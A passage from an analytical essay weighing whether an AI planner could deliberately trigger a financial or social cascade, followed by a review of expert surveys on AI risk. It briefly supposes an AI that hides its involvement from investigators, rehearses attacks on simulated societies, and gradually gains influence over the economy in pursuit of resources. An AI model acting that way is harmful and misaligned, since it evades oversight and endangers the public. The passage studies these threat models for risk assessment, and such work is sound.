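That would still not show how the agents behave together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that nobody can deduce from the parts alone. Its scenarios include herding among AI agents that trade electricity. To predict such behaviour, a planner would have to reproduce the agents' instructions, connections and situation as well as the model. The scenarios are exploratory, so they cannot show how often this difficulty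 would stop a planner in practice.

### Objections that weaken and objections that don't

A planner's first difficulty is that people's thresholds are hidden. Better AI would probably reduce this problem but not remove it. Inferring people's private opinions would not reveal their thresholds, and chance would still affect the outcome, as it did in the Music Lab experiment.

Better forecasting could help a planner only up to a point, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a plan works only if ten reactions in a row go as predicted. A planner that is right about each one 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of being right about all ten. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 60 per cent. But if chance events limit accuracy to 85 per cent, even the best possible planner has only a 20 per cent chance. A planner that could adjust its plan along the way would do better,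 but it would have to keep intervening, and each intervention would leave more evidence for investigators to find.

One objection is that society also reacts to manipulation. A more capable AI might hide its involvement for longer, making it harder to punish anyone or warn the public. Hiding the cascade itself would be harder, because most cascades spread when people notice what others are doing. Better AI therefore weakens the objection where the response depends on finding the culprit, as it might in a conflict like the one after the Samarra bombing. It does so much less where officials can contain the harm without finding anyone, as in a bank run.

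Nobody can rehearse an attack on a real country, though an AI planner might rehearse one on a simulated country. Present experiments give reasons to distrust such a simulation. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, the models behaved quite differently from the finance professionals, and extra guidance largely reversed the models' behaviour. Better models may imitate people more closely, but the planner could confirm this only by comparing them with real people in a similar crisis. A small trial would provide some evidence but would also alert officials. Simulations would become reliable much faster if institutions handed their decisions to AI agents, because the planner could then rehearse with copies of those agents. The reliability of a rehearsal therefore depends on how institutions use AI, and only partly on the planner's intelligence.

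Defenders can use AI too. A bank can search its own systems for flaws, and a regulator can look for unusual payments across hundreds of banks. Defenders also have powers that intelligence alone does not provide, such as access to confidential records and the legal authority to close a market or guarantee deposits. Improvements in AI do not weaken this objection if both sides have similar models and the defenders adopt them quickly. It weakens if an attacker gets far ahead of everyone else, or if cascades become too fast for officials to authorise a response. Barr's warning about bank runs by AI agents concerns the second possibility. Defenders who relied on the same model as the attacker could also share its blind spots.

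An AI would also need a reason to cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh describes the common argument that AIs with very different goals would all benefit from surviving and acquiring resources. Such an AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, so wrecking the economy would threaten its survival, much as Britain's campaign in 1914 hurt British banks. Gradually gaining influence over a working economy would suit it better. This objection weakens as robots become able to maintain the machinery without people. It does not apply to a person who used an AI to carry out the plan and did not care what happened next.

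Even if a perfect planner made the trigger and the spread certain, a catastrophe would still require officials to fail to contain the cascade and survivors to fail to rebuild. With the illustrative figure of one in ten for each of the four links, the planner would raise the chance of catastrophe from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. An AI clever enough to plan around the officials might also make containment less likely. To prevent rebuilding, though, it would probably have to keep acting against the survivors for years, which would be a war or an occupation rather than a single strategy that other people carry on.

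The case for a superior planner is strongest in a society that is already fragile and has handed many of its decisions to similar AI agents. It is much weaker in a society like today's, where people still make most of the important decisions.

### What surveys have asked

The most recent large shift in expert opinion appears in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* (2026), 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a salient risk, up from 50 per cent in the May report. The interviews, held in September and October, covered risks to US financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. In earlier editions, the New York Fed asked contacts at securities dealers, investment funds, advisory firms and universities which shocks would do the most harm to the functioning of the US financial system if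 they happened.

The survey is small. Earlier editions involved roughly two dozen people, and the main percentages reported this time require a panel of at least 23. If the panel had exactly 23 people, 20 of them named AI, perhaps eight or nine more than in the spring. A change in who took part could explain some of the increase.

The International Business Times headline *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) overstates the result. More respondents mentioned AI than any other risk, but according to the Federal Reserve's report, they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the most severe consequences. These answers overlap, because many of the people who named AI had AI-driven cyberattacks in mind.

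Much of the worry was about money invested in AI rather than what an AI system might do. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of bonds for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. The Federal Reserve estimated that related debts, guarantees and leases not yet begun might exceed $3 trillion. If AI companies earned less than investors expected, losses could pass between technology firms, private lenders and bondholders.

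Other surveys have covered far worse outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) exchanged arguments for several months.

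| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, autumn 2026 | Financial contacts, probably 23 | Risks to US financial stability over 12 to 18 months | 87% named AI |
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | AI researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI specialists | Chance that, by 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 12% |
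| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same question | Median about 2% |

The wording of the question affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the answer to the broader question. The answer to the narrower question should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The more specific question probably brought a vivid story to mind. Both surveys also predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

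None of these surveys included a question about the probability of a catastrophe that spreads through institutions, planned or not. Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate it either. The figures from Karger and colleagues cover every route by which AI might kill a tenth of humanity, including engineered diseases and war, so at most they set an upper limit on the probability of this route. That limit differs almost sixfold between the specialists and the superforecasters.

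Forecasters could make more progress by asking about each link in the chain separately, especially where the answer will be known within a few years. For example, they could estimate the chance that AI agents will spread a disruption from one bank to another before 2030, and the chance that regulators would then contain it within a week.
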